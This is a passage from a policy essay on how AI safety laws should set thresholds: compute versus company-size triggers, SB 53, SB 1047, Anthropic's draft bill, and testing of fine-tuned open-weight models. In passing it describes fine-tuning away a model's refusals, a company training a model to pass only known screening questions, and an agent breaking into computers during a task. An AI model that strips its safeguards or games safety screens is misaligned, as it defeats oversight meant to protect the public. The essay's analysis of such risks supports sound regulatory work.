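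Sacks's most specific objections concern a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked to the press. The company's head of federal affairs said it had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (excerpted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

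He discussed the proposed threshold again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He said the costs would reach smaller firms and independent developers, and that richer laboratories could absorb them more easily. The 10^27 figure is his, and developers publish few numbers to check it against.

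A 10^25 line would probably catch few small start-ups that train their own models today. At the price per operation that the Hermes 4 fine-tune implies, a run of that size costs about $21 million, and Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run. That is far beyond the twelve-person company, though not beyond a start-up with rich investors. Sacks did write "eventually", and prices are falling. If the price of computation halved every year, the same run would cost about $2.6 million after three years. (Appenzeller's figures imply that chip speeds have doubled yearly, but newer chips also cost more, so the price has probably fallen more slowly than that.)

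For companies that fine-tune, the wording of such a law would matter more than its compute threshold. Appenzeller says the average start-up in a16z's portfolio that develops a model starts from someone else's. If the law counted all of a model's training compute against any company that altered it, the twelve-person company would exceed the threshold at once, because its base model took 2×10^25 FLOP to train. Under California's definition of a developer, the law probably wouldn't cover the company. Sacks's warning is therefore right about a law that counts the base model's compute but, for now, mostly wrong about one that uses California's definition.

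Start-ups have raised the same worry about competition in a separate dispute. The Next Web reports that the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and two senior officials to oppose a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. Young companies build on these models because the models are cheap. The association argued that a ban would leave the market to a few very large companies and would not stop the models from spreading. This argument supports keeping access to base models, and it would be just as strong if every company had to test the models it used.

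Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. a16z owns shares in the start-ups that an exemption would help. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, signed the Little Tech Association's letters, as did the privacy company Proton. According to PYMNTS, Sacks's firm invested early in Uber, SpaceX, Palantir and Airbnb. Anthropic sells frontier models and could gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with.

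Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) names a16z and Y Combinator among the backers of the American Innovators Network, a coalition formed to represent start-ups in Washington. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* points out that the coalition later opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill that applies only to the very largest developers. Concern about paperwork for small companies doesn't explain that opposition very well.

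### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want the rules to turn on the company, for rather different reasons. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts relief for start-ups as one benefit, but its main concern is that rules about models miss much of the danger. (Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing it.)

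They argue that training computation is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A law could instead base its threshold directly on dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A careless company may let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its internal systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models, one a highly capable agent trained on no secret data about biological weapons, the other much weaker but trained on some of that data. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the two together might be. They compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in procedure can make a safe product risky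 overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Regulating the company also avoids deciding when an altered model counts as a new one, which is awkward when developers constantly fine-tune and combine models. A covered developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, however it divided them up.

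Their sample trigger covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development aimed at broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one. They suggest several variations, such as counting only spending on computing, or combining a spending figure with a compute threshold. They do not suggest revenue, which would serve their purpose badly. They want to identify companies working at the frontier, and a company may spend billions on research before it has anything to sell.

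The table compares the two approaches and the FRONTIER Act's July text, which uses both revenue and spending. Every company in the table except the first has trained its own model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Company | SB 53's heavier duties (revenue over $500 million) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger (over $1 billion a year on AI research) | FRONTIER Act's large tier (revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months) |
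|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-person fine-tuner, $3 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Start-up with no sales, spending $1.5 billion a year on AI | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue and $400 million in total AI spending | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Laboratory with $4 billion in revenue, spending $3 billion a year on AI | Covered | Covered | Covered |

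The spending trigger handles the start-up and the retailer better than revenue does, but it still exempts the twelve-person company. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier may one day help many people build biological weapons, and say they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate such models. Strict controls on possessing or using them would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. If such models emerge, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models.

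### What compliance costs

The fixed-cost argument depends on how large the costs are, but its supporters mostly describe them without giving estimates. Appenzeller describes start-ups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. He says that writing an impact report would slow such a company substantially, because it would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm, and that it might decide to stay out of a regulated market. He hears this in board meetings and knows the companies well, but he has also invested in them, and he doesn't estimate the cost in dollars or hours. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter article from 2025, calls compliance programmes on that law's scale expensive but also gives no figure.

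The evidence that compliance is cheap is just as indirect. Transformer infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois bill that frontier companies don't expect it to be onerous, even though it adds outside audits to California's transparency rules. That may be true of companies with billions of dollars, but the endorsements are not evidence about a company with $3 million. They are also consistent with Sacks's theory that large laboratories welcome costs their rivals cannot bear.

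The case for an exemption depends a good deal on the duty. Publishing facts that the company already knows is cheap. If California did treat the twelve-person company as a smaller frontier developer, the company would have to publish a transparency report. That would cost $14,000, or about 0.5% of yearly revenue, if an employee spent 40 hours on it at $100 an hour and a lawyer spent 20 hours checking it at $500 an hour. The next report could reuse much of the text.

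To test for dangerous abilities, the company would need people who know enough biology or computer security to design the tests and judge the answers, and it would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever it changed the model. If one round cost $150,000 and the company released two versions a year, it would spend $300,000 a year, a tenth of its revenue. These prices are invented for illustration, but the real difference in cost between the two kinds of duty is probably large.

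If so, the case for exempting low-revenue firms from tests and audits is much stronger than the case for exempting them from producing documents. SB 53 already divides its duties roughly this way.

Lawmakers could also try to make audits cheaper, but their quality might suffer. Anthropic's draft bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A small company could perhaps afford such an audit, but nobody would learn much from it.

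### Where a revenue line goes wrong

SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Hardly any of these are likely to come under the law, because a company must also train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. At the Hermes 4 price, the final run alone would cost about $210 million. According to the article, such companies will probably license a model and customise it instead, which would keep them outside the law.

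Failing to cover a rich start-up is a more serious error. Appenzeller mentions teams as small as a couple of PhD students who have raised more than $100 million, enough in his view to train a model near what some people would call the frontier. Such a company may have no sales, in which case SB 53 would spare it the heavier duties even if its model crossed 10^26 FLOP. *More on SB 53* objects that such a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". But the article argues that the law's costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, so it isn't calling for wider coverage. It attributes the exemption to coalition-building in the legislature.

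Supporters can reply that a successful start-up won't stay exempt for long. a16z mentions a company with few employees whose sales reached a rate of $500 million a year after about 15 months, and complains that such a company could soon face the same duties as Google. But SB 53 measures size by revenue in the previous calendar year. If the company started in January and reached that rate at the end of March the next year, it would not count as large until the January after that, two years after it started, even if its sales kept growing. The delay gives it time to hire compliance staff, but one of the industry's fastest-growing developers could also sell a frontier model for two years without a safety framework.

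A company might also split itself up to stay under the revenue threshold, much as firms in other industries have stayed small to avoid rules. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates, which deals with the simplest kind of split. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and regulators have long treated closely linked companies as one, for example through tests of common control in banking. They think this would work especially well in AI because there are so few frontier companies that an artificial split would be obvious.

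However, these rules depend on ownership and control, and a contract between independent companies can involve neither. *More on SB 53* warns that size exemptions favour large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. For example, a large company could pay an independent start-up to train a model and then license the result. a16z concedes that companies may outsource their training to get around a threshold.

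A more basic reply is that small companies have few users. A company that charges $20 a month and earns $3 million a year from subscriptions has 12,500 subscribers. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, this is a fair reason to worry less about the twelve-person company than about a laboratory with hundreds of millions of users. But laws like SB 53 are about catastrophes. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one customer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the company's revenue is a very poor guide to that risk.

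Supporters of exemption generally don't want to free small companies from all law. For example, a16z would punish harmful uses of AI whatever the size of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, doubt that rules about use are less burdensome. They point to a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses using AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for many decisions about customers and job applicants. They argue that its wording was so broad that it might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media.

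Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt, but the reason is weaker if the company could never pay the damages. A firm with $3 million in revenue would probably go bankrupt whether it caused $100 million in damage or $1 billion, so the larger figure gives it no extra reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance might restore some of the incentive, but an insurer would want to know what the model can do before setting a price, so the company might have to pay for the tests anyway.

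## The case for thresholds that apply whatever the company's size

A revenue exemption can treat two companies differently when they sell the same model. People who want thresholds that ignore size start from the model instead. Their argument has three premises:

1. The danger from a model comes from what it can do.
2. A copy of the model gives that ability to whoever holds it.
3. Safety duties should follow the danger.

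Duties should therefore depend on what a model can do. A company with twelve employees should have the same duties as one with twelve thousand if they hold the same model.

Few people argue that thresholds should ignore company size entirely. Even Anthropic, which wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, adds a company-size condition when it drafts a legal rule. The argument's premises also need some qualification.

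### Ability, reach and intent

What a model can do is only part of the danger. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus does no harm until somebody who wants to do harm asks it. A rough formula for misuse is:

expected harm = users × share who would attempt misuse × chance the model makes an attempt succeed × damage if it does

The number of users depends on the company, not the model. Suppose one user in a million would try to build a weapon. A laboratory with 500 million users would have about 500 such users, while the twelve-person company, with 12,500 subscribers, would have about one chance in 80 of having any. On these numbers, the company is 40,000 times less dangerous than the laboratory, even though both offer the same model.

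This is a good argument for size exemptions, but the calculation assumes that dangerous users are spread evenly across companies. Someone planning an attack would look for the supplier with the weakest safeguards, which could easily be a small company that nobody checks. An exemption also covers every small company at once, so the risk depends on how many users they have in total. A company that publishes its altered weights may have a million downloads even if it has no revenue.

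Intent is harder to deal with. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That is surely right, and it makes duties on such businesses harder to justify. An attacker can download the original model without dealing with the twelve-person company. The company adds to the danger only if it makes the model more capable, weakens its safeguards, or offers it to people who could not have run it themselves. There may be many such people, because a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server full of data-centre chips. A duty covering only what the company adds would be much lighter than one covering everything the model can do.

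Some risks don't require a malicious user. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, lists loss of control of AI systems as a catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research that could speed up the other three. An agent that breaks into other people's computers while doing an ordinary task is dangerous even if its user means well. How much damage it does depends partly on the tools and permissions its operator gives it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, therefore rate systems on capability, how independently they act and where people use them, and go by the highest of the three ratings. The same weights could rate low in a chatbot and high in an agent that controls critical infrastructure.

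The premise about copies is more convincing. An exact copy can do whatever the original can, if the holder has the chips to run it. An altered copy may be more or less capable, and it may have lost the safeguards, so somebody has to check it.

Duties should follow the danger, but each duty must also reduce the danger enough to justify the burden it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would add that some dangers come from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. That supports having rules about companies as well, but it doesn't justify ignoring a dangerous model because its owner is small.

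A model's capabilities should therefore decide whether anyone examines it, but the argument doesn't support identical duties for every holder. Those duties can reasonably depend on the holder's reach, how it deploys the model and what changes it has made to the model.

### Computation as a stand-in for ability

Nobody can test every model, so a regulator needs a way to choose which ones to examine. One version of the approach that ignores company size chooses them by the amount of computation used in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons for this. The main reason is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. In addition, no developer can train a model without computation, and developers can estimate the amount before training and outsiders can check it afterwards.

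As computation increases, a model's loss (the amount of error in its predictions) falls quite predictably, but practical abilities can arrive suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. A regulator can use a compute threshold to identify the range where unexpected, dangerous abilities are more likely, but not to determine whether a particular model has them. The article therefore recommends the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research organisation GovAI, largely agrees and calls training computation currently the most suitable metric for this purpose.

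The filter also spares many people from testing. Without one, a regulator would have to demand tests from every student who trains a toy model, or trust developers to report when they had built something dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. The article came up again in June 2026, when Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, publicly debated whether to drop them. Lawmakers who dropped compute thresholds would still need a way to decide who has to test, and the obvious replacement is company size.

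A fixed threshold goes out of date, however. The law-journal article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. That is a factor of 16 over three years, so a legislature that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would have to lower it to about 6×10^24 to keep covering models of the same ability. Epoch AI adds that further training after pre-training can improve a model a great deal with relatively little computation, so total training computation may become a worse guide to ability.

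Loss itself is a possible alternative. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss on the pre-trained model, before later training teaches it to write code or refuse harmful requests. Loss would therefore miss most of what a fine-tuner does.

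Thresholds based on computation have a similar problem with fine-tuned models, and moving the threshold doesn't solve it. Whether or not the law counts the original training run, almost everyone who fine-tunes a given model falls on the same side of the threshold, whether they taught it Welsh or removed its refusals. Somebody has to examine what the altered model does to tell these cases apart.

### What Anthropic proposes

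In the July statement, Amodei calls for mandatory pre-release safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk, but he wants that risk assessed case by case through testing. He also says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

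Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, "such as those from startups and academia". This exemption is based on capability, but the wording implies that a start-up's model is one of the less capable ones. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption would cover the twelve-person company, a start-up with a capable model.

Anthropic's legislative proposal does settle it. Under the framework of June 2026, a covered developer must meet both of these conditions:

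- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

So the 10^25 FLOP threshold comes with a size condition, and the twelve-person company would be exempt however dangerous its model was. The proposal handles rich start-ups and large retailers better than California's law does, because its size condition includes research spending and counts only revenue from AI. But a developer with $300 million in AI revenue and an $800 million research budget would be exempt even if it had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

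Anthropic says the financial thresholds are meant "to capture very large developers" and reflect its current understanding of what it takes to train a dangerous model. Publicly available weights undermine that reasoning too. In the framework, Anthropic notes that dangerous models may come to need less computation, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense, and it calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

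Anthropic used to favour transparency rules alone. In the essay behind the framework, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for the risks. A law written then, he writes, might have created pointless compliance work and missed the real dangers.

The draft bill that reached the press in October 2026 probably has the same scope as the framework. A spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) said the draft "represents the proposals" in the framework. David Sacks, who objected to the draft "as written" in the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, evidently expected it to reach much further. If the bill includes the size condition, it could cover most of Silicon Valley only after most companies there had passed $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

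The draft relies on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a laboratory and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. The harm would have to be large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

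The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Combined with a size condition, this could widen the coverage gap. California now requires even small frontier developers to report critical incidents. If a federal law exempted those developers and also overrode the state rule, they would have no such duty, unless the override applied only to companies that the federal law covers.

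Amodei's more recent position leaves more to the states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for federal legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the laboratories. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a later passage in which Amodei wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

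### How to test a model that someone has altered

Most of the testing needed to apply a capability threshold to fine-tuned models can be done once, on the original model. This avoids running a full set of tests on each fine-tuned model, which would be extremely expensive. The following arrangement, which uses parts of existing proposals, is one way to do this.

The altered model would initially inherit the original's test results. SB 1047 had a legal category that could have been used for this purpose. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the bill treated a copy fine-tuned with 3×10^25 FLOP or less as a "covered model derivative" rather than a new covered model.

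Toh and Jain object that an evaluation of the original model reveals little about its derivatives, since a modifier can remove the safeguards that helped it pass. This is a good objection to applying the original's ordinary test results to its derivatives. The objection is weaker if the testers also train away the original's refusals and try to improve its dangerous skills. Toh and Jain themselves call resistance to such hostile fine-tuning the test that matters for any open-weight release.

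If the testers remove the model's safeguards, try as hard as they can, and still get no useful help with a biological weapon, a modifier who makes small changes can rely on that result with some confidence, because people with more expertise have already tried harder. The result is weaker evidence when a modifier has unusual data or a new training method. If the model does give useful help without its safeguards, every copy is only as safe as the safeguards it has, and the modifier knows that it has to keep them.

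The rule also needs a trigger for new tests, and the one in Anthropic's framework would adapt well. It requires a developer to publish new test results when a model is "materially more capable" in one of the risk categories than anything the developer has deployed before, or when it has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A developer that modifies an existing model would compare the modified version with the original.

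A cheap screening test could show whether an altered model meets the trigger. The company would give the original and the altered copy the same mix of harmful requests and tests of relevant knowledge. Suppose the original refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the rule calls for a closer look if a copy refuses fewer than 920. A copy that refuses 950 would not need a closer look. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret, because otherwise a company could train its model to refuse just those questions. The company would also declare the kind of data it had trained on and any new tools it had given the model.

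If the screen shows that a closer look is needed, the evaluator tests only what has changed. For example, new training data on viruses would require biological tests, and a new ability to run programs on other computers would require cyber tests.

Here is how the twelve-person company would fare in three cases:

- **It trains the model on insurance letters.** The altered model refuses about as often as the original and knows no more biology. The company files the results of the screen and starts selling.
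- **It removes the refusals because customers find them annoying.** The screen shows this at once. If the original was harmless even when stripped, the company can go ahead. If not, an expensive new test would add little, since the danger is already known. The company has to put a filter on its server or train the refusals back in.
- **It trains the model on virology papers for a drug company.** The model may now know things that the original did not, so it needs a proper biological evaluation before release.

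The filter in the second case would count only because the company keeps the altered model on its own server.

### Who pays

In the third case, testing two releases a year at the invented price of $150,000 for a full round would cost the company a tenth of its revenue. A smaller firm might have to pay more than it earns.

But most altered models would probably need only the screen. If that cost $2,000 in staff time and computing, screening two releases a year would cost $4,000, or about 0.13% of revenue, which the company could pay itself. Fines need not ruin it either, because Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with global revenue.

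Someone other than the developer could pay for the full tests. The framework suggests government funding or a common industry fund, mainly to keep evaluators financially independent of the developers they examine, and expresses the hope that a government agency will eventually be able to do evaluations itself. The draft bill is less strict and would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny reports TechCrunch's doubt that this would keep the money from influencing the evaluation. The framework deals better with companies that shop around for a lenient evaluator, because it would have agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

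The cost of public testing would depend mostly on how many models fail the screen and need full tests. With 10,000 commercial variants a year and full tests at $150,000 each, the total would be $30 million if 2% failed and $300 million if 20% did. Nobody has run such a system, so either figure could be badly wrong. A public fund would encourage companies to be careless about triggering tests. To discourage this, it could refuse to pay when a company had removed safeguards on purpose.

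The case is harder when nobody has tested the original model, perhaps because its developer is in a country without such a rule. The first small company to alter that model should not have to pay for all the testing. It would make more sense for a public body to test each important open-weight model once and publish the results for everyone who builds on it.

### Thousands of variants

Toh and Jain say that public sites host millions of models. They add that a substantial share are altered versions of a fairly small number of originals, which makes it attractive to let altered versions inherit the originals' results. Even so, no agency could read a filing for every model.

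An exemption for harmless changes would be safer if it depended on the result of the screen rather than on the subject of the training data, such as recipes or legal forms. Toh and Jain cite research in which fine-tuning on even innocent data weakened a model's safeguards. A model that passed the screen would need no approval or waiting period, and the company would only have to keep the result in case a regulator asked for it. The rule could also exempt people who alter a model privately and never supply it to anyone.

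This works for companies that a regulator can identify. It does much less about an anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, and as other people modify the copy and upload it again, it gets harder to tell who did what. The regulator can fine the twelve-person company for skipping the screen, but it may never find the uploader, so it would need the cooperation of whoever hosts the files.

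### Whether leading laboratories gain

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the two companies, which sell access to closed models, would benefit if open-weight models faced more scrutiny. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls mandatory testing defensible in principle, but notes that the position comes from a well-capitalised laboratory. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on open-weight models and that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". The effects of the rule matter more than his motives, which are hard to check.

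Those effects would be uneven even if regulators applied the rule fairly. A closed laboratory can use filters on its own servers to pass a test, and it can cut off users who get around them. An open-weight model has to pass without these safeguards, so it could get a different result from a closed model with the same underlying abilities. Supporters of testing would call this accurate, since the open model is easier to misuse. Still, the open model's developers would lose business to competitors whose models are no less capable, and some of the open developers' customers are small companies that cannot afford closed models.

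The advantage would be smaller if the leading laboratories paid into a fund for testing everyone else's models and had no say in choosing the evaluators or writing the test questions. Better technical safeguards for open weights would also help. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which he considers promising. If a developer could leave a dangerous module out of the public release, an open-weight model might pass the same test as a closed one.

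## The case for placing duties on those who release and host models

A screening test does nothing about modifiers the regulator never finds, and there are many modifiers. Some people would therefore put the main duties on organisations that are fewer and easier to find: developers that publish weights, sites that store them, and companies that run them or rent out chips. Others would rely mostly on lawsuits after harm occurs.

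Williams and colleagues compare these options in their article on downstream developers. They expect that rules for upstream developers will be necessary, and that a small group of modifiers may eventually need rules of their own.

### Why modifiers are hard to regulate

A modifier can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, or make the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Tom Davidson and others that measured gains in capability by how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the techniques it studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A fivefold gain would bring the twelve-person company's model, trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, level on that benchmark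 with a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, though the total computation used to train it would barely increase.

Rules that apply directly to those who modify models would let a regulator step in when a modification makes a model dangerous. But the rules would cover a large and fast-growing group. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Some small firms would leave the market because of the cost of complying, and others would ignore the rules because they didn't expect them to be enforced.

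Rules for upstream developers keep the number of regulated companies small, but the regulator might have no power over a modifier who strips out the safeguards. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do. To protect themselves, developers might ban all modifications or monitor their customers closely.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, and a requirement that upstream developers consider likely modifications when they assess risk. Governments would meanwhile watch for harm from modified models. If direct rules became necessary, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and one of these was also true:

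- The modifier had knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way.
- The modifier had some other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in ability at high-risk tasks.

Such a modifier would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against the risk.

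Under this test, the twelve-person company would have duties if it removed the model's refusals, and probably also if it trained the model on virology papers, but not if it trained the model on insurance letters. If the insurance letters weakened the refusals and the company didn't notice, the test would miss the change. A compulsory screen would catch it, but every seller of an altered model would have to run one.

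Williams and colleagues also concede that many upstream duties would be impractical for open models. In the table, some of their suggestions apply to both kinds of release.

| Duty on the original developer | Model on the developer's own servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check who wants to modify the model | Can refuse access | Anyone with a copy can pass it on |
| Watch for harmful changes | Can inspect training data and use | Cannot see either |
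| Forbid risky changes | Can block many of them | Can only forbid them in the licence |
| Leave a safety margin in the risk assessment | Possible | Possible, but the margin must last as long as the copies do |
| Tell modifiers which changes raise the risk | Possible | Possible |

For open-weight models, then, most of the useful work has to happen before release.

### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

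California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put most of the responsibility on the original developer. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess, before release, whether such a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" (roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), and to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. They could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

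These duties extended to altered copies. Responsibility passed to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The result then counted as a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer.

The twelve-person company's usual base model is too small for this law to cover. If the company used the larger one, trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, its fine-tuning would take 2×10^21 FLOP, which is 1/15,000 of the amount that would make the company responsible. A project the size of Hermes 4 would also fall below the thresholds, by a factor of about 210 on computation and 34 on cost.

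At the Hermes 4 price, 3×10^25 FLOP would cost about $62 million, so in practice responsibility would depend on the computation figure. If the price fell more than sixfold, responsibility would then depend on the $10 million figure. A modifier could use more than 3×10^25 FLOP for less than $10 million, and the original developer would remain responsible.

The usual objection is that nobody can answer for every later change to a model. A Washington Examiner commentary argues against making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build". SB 1047 didn't go quite that far. It required reasonable care rather than a guarantee against harm, and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down covered only copies under their control.

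The objection is strong when the modifier adds something the original developer didn't supply. Suppose a company spends $50,000 fine-tuning another developer's model on unpublished virology data. The original developer has never seen the data and can't test for its effects, but SB 1047 would have left the safety duties with that developer and given the company none.

The case against holding a developer responsible for a modified model is much weaker when the modifier only removes the model's refusals, because every developer of an open-weight model knows that somebody will do this. If the model gives serious help with a weapon once the refusals are gone, keeping the weights private may be the only way for the developer to take reasonable care. The disagreement is then about whether the law should ever prevent an open release.

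In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected instead that the bill selected models by size and cost and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A narrower proposal would require developers to test a model before release, assuming that someone will remove its safeguards. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

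The testers would make the model as dangerous as they could, then leave a margin for what other people might manage later. Suppose a score of 50 on some test means the model can give serious help with a weapon. With its safeguards stripped out, the model scores 30, and the best known techniques raise that to 40, leaving a margin of 10 points. If techniques improve by 5 points a year, that margin will be gone in two years.

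By then it will be too late to withdraw the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) lists this among the risks that current rules are not equipped to address. Even an industry letter defending open weights, hosted by Microsoft (2026), describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse". Before release, a developer therefore has to predict several years of other people's progress, and nobody has a good method for that.

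The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* questions whether controls should be placed on the model. It argues that the main obstacle to making biological or chemical weapons is a lack of practical skill, laboratories and materials, and that closed models can provide much of the same text. This argument supports measures such as better checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. It applies much less to cyberattacks, because an attacker may need little more than the model and a computer.

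### Hosting sites, sellers of access and cloud providers

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, would leave published weights unrestricted and rely on the companies that provide access to models to prevent harm. He thinks these companies may be the "least-cost avoiders", a law and economics term for those who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A company that sells access can see new accounts, payment details and patterns in what customers ask. Stout's main example is distillation by a rival, which takes a huge number of queries, but the same records could also reveal a customer planning an attack.

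This argument applies to the twelve-person company, because it also sells access. It knows its customers and can put a filter on its server, which the original developer cannot do. A law that placed duties on everyone who sells access to a capable model would cover the company unless lawmakers added a size exemption.

Other hosts know less about how people use the models. A site such as Hugging Face can take down a model whose uploader advertises that it never refuses requests, or ask uploaders for test results, but it doesn't see what people do with a file after downloading it. A cloud provider that only rents out chips may know little more than who the customer is and how much computing they use.

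SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which meant at least 10^26 FLOP. The twelve-person company's fine-tuning is 50,000 times smaller, so its provider wouldn't have had to identify the company.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants to build some of the checks into the chips. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models pushes people towards informal channels and foreign providers that nobody supervises. He favours a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an extra processor that checks how the AI chip is being used. He proposes three rules to start with:

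- The chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computation.
- The most capable models would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- The chips would have to check in with an authority from time to time, and would lose some of their abilities if they didn't.

The record would probably miss the changes that matter most here because, as Gomes himself points out, removing a model's safeguards takes a negligible amount of computation. A threshold low enough to cover the twelve-person company's fine-tuning would also cover many harmless projects. It is also hard to see how the rule against copying could apply to weights that are already public.

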